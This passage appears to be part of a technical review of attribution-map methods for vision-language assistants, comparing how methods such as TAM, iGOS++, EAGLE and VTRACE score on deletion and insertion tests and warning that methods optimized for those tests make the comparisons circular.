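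TAM's results also depend heavily on the assistant. On LLaVA-1.5, its insertion area was 0.386 and its deletion area was 0.416, so the map did slightly worse than chance if both curves used the same fill. The map hit the box only 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that TAM works only on stronger assistants because it relies on activations and doesn't measure causes. TAM is therefore a reasonable tool for finding the object a word refers to in a Qwen or InternVL model, but the evidence that it shows what produced the answer is much weaker.

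### Methods that optimize the curves

Some methods search for a map that scores well on deletion and insertion tests. Outscoring other methods on those tests is then weak evidence of faithfulness, because these methods were optimized for them.

Xing and colleagues adapted iGOS++ to do this with a soft mask R, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. With a blurred picture as the empty image I_∅, their method in effect minimizes

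f(I ∖ R) − f(I_∅ ∪ R) + penalty(R)

The first term is the target score after the masked region is deleted, and the second is the score when only that region is visible. The penalty keeps the mask small and smooth. The search adjusts R step by step using gradients and took 7.4 seconds per example.

They then compared their map with others on deletion and insertion, and it won every comparison. They conclude that this ensures their later analysis of where assistants look is reliable. That conclusion is too strong, since the wins mostly show that the optimization worked.

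The comparison is more informative about the three baselines, which don't optimize the curves. Their ranking changed with the assistant. IIA, which accumulates gradients over several steps, had the best deletion area for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP at 0.401, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.679 and an attention-based method at 0.778. For LLaVA-OneVision, a related assistant that processes images at several resolutions, IIA was last at 0.576, behind Grad-CAM at 0.341 and the attention-based method at 0.528.

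EAGLE's objective is even closer to the test. It divides the image into about 64 irregular regions and repeatedly adds the region that most increases the sum of the sufficiency and necessity scores, F. For an order of N regions, let S_r be the first r of them, and let n be the number of answer tokens. If the target score is the sum of the token probabilities, then

(1/N) · Σ_r F(S_r) ≈ n + insertion area − deletion area

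Since n is fixed, the stated goal amounts to finding the order with the highest SRG. EAGLE picks one region at a time, so it only approximates that order. Even so, ranking 64 regions takes 64 · 65 / 2 = 2,080 evaluations of the objective.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how directly the objective controls the scores. They removed one part of it at a time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions:

| Objective | Insertion area | Deletion area |
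|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Without the necessity score, deletion gets worse, and without the sufficiency score, insertion gets worse.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) moves the search into training. A separate network learns to produce maps for an image classifier, with the deletion and insertion areas as its objective. Both areas depend on sorting the pixels, and the sorted order jumps when two scores swap places, so it provides no useful gradient. The paper therefore replaces the sort with a soft version in which each pixel belongs partly to several ranks. Summing the first k ranks gives a soft mask of the top k pixels, and the network can learn from the classifier's response to it.

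A trained network is less exposed to one form of circularity because it has to predict a good order for a new image in one pass, while EAGLE and iGOS++ can try out masks on the image they explain. (The network's optional refinement step brings this search back.) The broader problem remains, because the network learns whatever orders produce good curves, including orders that exploit odd reactions to masked images. Schinagl and colleagues train on regions of varying size, partly to prevent such shortcuts at the level of single pixels. Their method explains image classifiers, and they report no results for assistants.

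Training can create circularity in the assistant as well. Gong and colleagues reward Qwen2.5-VL for answers whose maps fall inside boxes that people drew around the relevant region. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and accuracy improved on several benchmarks. But they treat the overlap as a measure of faithful reasoning, and they ran their deletion and insertion tests on the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A trained assistant could learn to produce the rewarded map while still depending on other regions in ways the map doesn't show. Repeating the deletion test on the trained assistant would check this.

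### What EAGLE's gains show

Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE beats existing methods by an average of 20.0% on insertion and 13.4% on deletion in captioning, and by 20.6% and 8.1% in visual question answering. These are relative improvements. The captioning figures match the averages over whole sentences for three of the four assistants, but the question-answering figures match the averages for "sensitive" tokens only, those whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the image is masked. Over whole answers, the gains in question answering are about 5% for insertion and 4% for deletion.

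The gains also depend on how good the competing methods were. The next table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area for the whole-sentence results. If both curves use the same fill, a random order would average a difference of zero.

| Assistant and images | LLaVA-CAM | iGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.241 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, COCO | −0.012 | 0.055 | 0.302 |
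| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMVP | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMVP | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, MMVP | −0.011 | 0.012 | 0.123 |

LLaVA-CAM performs at about chance in every row, and iGOS++ is often only slightly better. EAGLE clearly finds orders that the other two miss, but a large percentage gain over a near-random map is easy to achieve.

The result for iGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 and MMVP is surprising. Chen and colleagues found a difference of 0.002 between the insertion and deletion areas, while Xing and colleagues reported 0.445 (0.811 for insertion and 0.366 for deletion). A method can evidently do much worse in a rival's comparison than in its developers' own. Xing and colleagues normalized the scores, kept only questions that depended on the image and selected the tokens that the image affected. Token selection alone can't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues found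 a difference of only 0.004 even for sensitive tokens. They describe iGOS++ as sensitive to its parameters, so different settings may be responsible.

Chen and colleagues ran two further tests. One was the pointing game on LLaVA-1.5, where EAGLE's highest-scoring point fell inside the object's box for 81% of words, compared with 66% for iGOS++. EAGLE's search doesn't use the boxes, so this result is independent of the search objective, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

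The other test used wrong answers on RePOPE. When the assistant wrongly answered "Yes", each method explained "No" instead, and regions were then removed to correct the answer. Removing at most 10% of the regions corrected 77.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors with EAGLE and 37.5% with iGOS++. This could help diagnose mistakes, but as a test of faithfulness it again favors EAGLE, which searches for regions whose presence or absence changes the probability of a chosen answer.

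This test also shows that a steep curve proves only that some regions can support an answer, which may not be the answer the assistant gave. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE's insertion area was 0.799 and its deletion area 0.033, apparently for the answer the assistant had rejected when it saw the whole picture. Region orders that produce such curves are easy to find if the assistant said "Yes" because of one misleading object, since most other parts of the image support "No".

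An independent test would have to measure something the search never optimized. Both a test on images with planted words and the blank-image check that exposed EQO would do this. A tester could also score EAGLE's order with a fill that the search didn't use.

Search methods also give a scale for judging the other methods. Chen and colleagues suggest in their supplement that EAGLE clarifies a "potential upper bound" for explanations. Strictly, the order it finds gives a lower bound on the best possible curve, since a better order may exist. Even so, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions, an SRG of 0.053 looks small next to the 0.241 reached by a search.

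### Different budgets, curves and removals

Comparisons within one study avoid the differences between assistants and datasets, so they show more clearly what the measure itself does.

Gong and colleagues report scores at budgets of 5%, 15% and 30%. Their own map estimates how much each image token adds directly to the logit of an answer token through attention, and keeps only the positive contributions. It needs no extra pass through the model. The table gives their results for OpenPSG, a set of images with detailed outlines of objects and background. Scores are scaled so that a blank image gets 0 and the original gets 100.

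| Map | Deletion at 5% | Deletion at 15% | Deletion at 30% | Insertion at 5% | Insertion at 15% | Insertion at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions | 71.5 | 59.3 | 49.1 | −2.7 | 9.2 | 35.9 |
| AttnLRP | 84.6 | 71.5 | 58.5 | −11.8 | 3.9 | 39.7 |
| TAM | 82.9 | 77.0 | 69.8 | −3.7 | 8.4 | 30.9 |
| Attention rollout | 87.8 | 73.6 | 59.3 | −8.4 | −2.8 | 24.4 |
| Raw attention | 85.1 | 77.4 | 68.7 | −7.1 | −6.5 | 10.6 |
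| Grad-CAM | 87.3 | 82.5 | 76.6 | −7.1 | −2.3 | 16.1 |

AttnLRP ranks last on insertion at 5% and first at 30%. The ranking at 5% means little because every score there is negative. Showing the assistant a few fragments on a blank background made its answer less likely than showing it nothing, so the ranking mostly reflects which fragments reduced that likelihood least. The deletion result is steadier, with the map of direct contributions ranking first at all three budgets, both here and on COCO.

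The order also holds in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Their method, ERCR, averages maps drawn from three sizes of the same image and subtracts patterns shared with the maps of earlier words. They compared it with TAM and CAM, an older activation map, on object words in COCO captions. ERCR came first, TAM second and CAM third in all 24 comparisons, which covered four assistants, three budgets and two curves. The overlap score gave the same order.

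The size of ERCR's lead depends on the budget. On Qwen2-VL-2B, restoring the top 10% of the image raised the word's log-probability by 2.209 with ERCR and 2.000 with TAM. At 30% the gains were almost equal, at 2.825 and 2.792. All three methods compare image tokens with the weights for the explained word, and ERCR and TAM refine that idea, which probably helps keep the order stable. The comparison doesn't show how ERCR would rank against AttnLRP or occlusion on the curves.

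Yuan and colleagues removed either image patches alone or patches and prompt words together. Their method, VTRACE, came first on both curves under both conditions on all six benchmarks, but the order behind it changed. With only patches removed, AttnLRP, rollout and FlashTrace (which follows contributions through a limited number of reasoning steps) each came second at least once. With words removed as well, FlashTrace came second on both curves for at least five of the six benchmarks.

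The joint test requires a method to compare patches with words, as well as rank each kind of token. To make the two comparable, VTRACE measures how much the answer's log-probability falls when the whole image, the whole prompt or both are masked, then rescales the image scores so that the totals for image and text match these effects. The rescaling can't change the order of the patches, and in an ablation it left the image-only areas at 0.631 and 0.327. In the joint test it improved insertion from 0.602 to 0.610 and deletion from 0.200 to 0.187. Rescaling uses the same kind of measurement as the test, but it sets only one number per answer, so it gives VTRACE less freedom than a search over regions.

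The larger improvement comes from tracing evidence through the written reasoning. VTRACE estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later token, then adds up all the paths from the image to the answer. In one example, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, but second when indirect paths were included. Removing the indirect paths lowered the average image-only insertion area from 0.631 to 0.578.

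That seems to conflict with the work of Gong and colleagues. Their direct map did well, and they cite earlier work to argue that indirect contributions are minor. The type of answer may explain the difference. Gong and colleagues tested faithfulness on image descriptions, while Yuan and colleagues explained long answers in which the model could write down what it saw and use those words later.

Yuan and colleagues also used a scoring rule called MAS, which depends on the size of a map's scores as well as their order. They compared VTRACE with the strongest rival on each measure, separately for right and wrong answers, and VTRACE led in all 16 comparisons. For right answers in the joint test, its deletion area was 0.171 against 0.209 under the usual scoring, and 0.235 against 0.338 under MAS. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on ignoring the size of the scores. The rival is listed only as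 "best baseline", which can be a different method each time, so the results don't show whether MAS reorders the other methods.

### Why the order changes

Sparse and dense maps do well on different measures. A map with a few bright patches can have high precision but will have low overlap with a large object. A map that spreads over half the picture will cover the object but also mark much that the answer doesn't need. Sparse maps also cause a problem on the curves. If a method sets 80% of the patches to exactly zero, it doesn't rank them, so most of the curve depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program goes row by row from the top, the result partly measures where the object is.

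Deletion and insertion also ignore the size of the scores, although size determines the colours a reader sees. Schinagl and colleagues therefore treat the task as learning to sort. Object overlap uses size, because the threshold between bright and dark depends on it.

Averages can hide differences between images. Suppose method P beats method Q by 0.05 on 60 images and loses by 0.10 on the other 40. P is better on most images, but its average is lower by 0.01. Removing enough of those 40 images would reverse the ranking. The main tables from Gong, Liang, Yuan, Chen and their colleagues give averages without the spread across images, so readers can't tell how often the leading method wins. The synergy benchmark does report the spread.

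The 2019 study by Tomsett and colleagues shows that the problem predates these assistants. A ranking is more convincing if it also holds on a second random half of the images, and researchers can check this without running the model again.

### Which assistants the results cover

Nearly all of these results come from assistants with downloadable weights and between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Many still use LLaVA-1.5, from 2023. Xing and colleagues included one larger model, the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision. Their method's deletion area was nearly the same for this model as for the 7-billion version (0.304 and 0.305), and its insertion area was slightly lower (0.754 and 0.778).

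There is little evidence about the leading commercial assistants. Attention, gradient and propagation methods need access to the weights, which the companies keep private. Deletion and insertion curves need only the probability of a fixed answer, but a commercial service may not provide that either. A tester can still hide regions of the image and count how often the answer changes.

Results from open assistants may not hold for commercial ones, since the ranks of TAM and IIA differ from one open assistant to another. Anyone who wants to use a region map with a commercial assistant would have to test it on that assistant.
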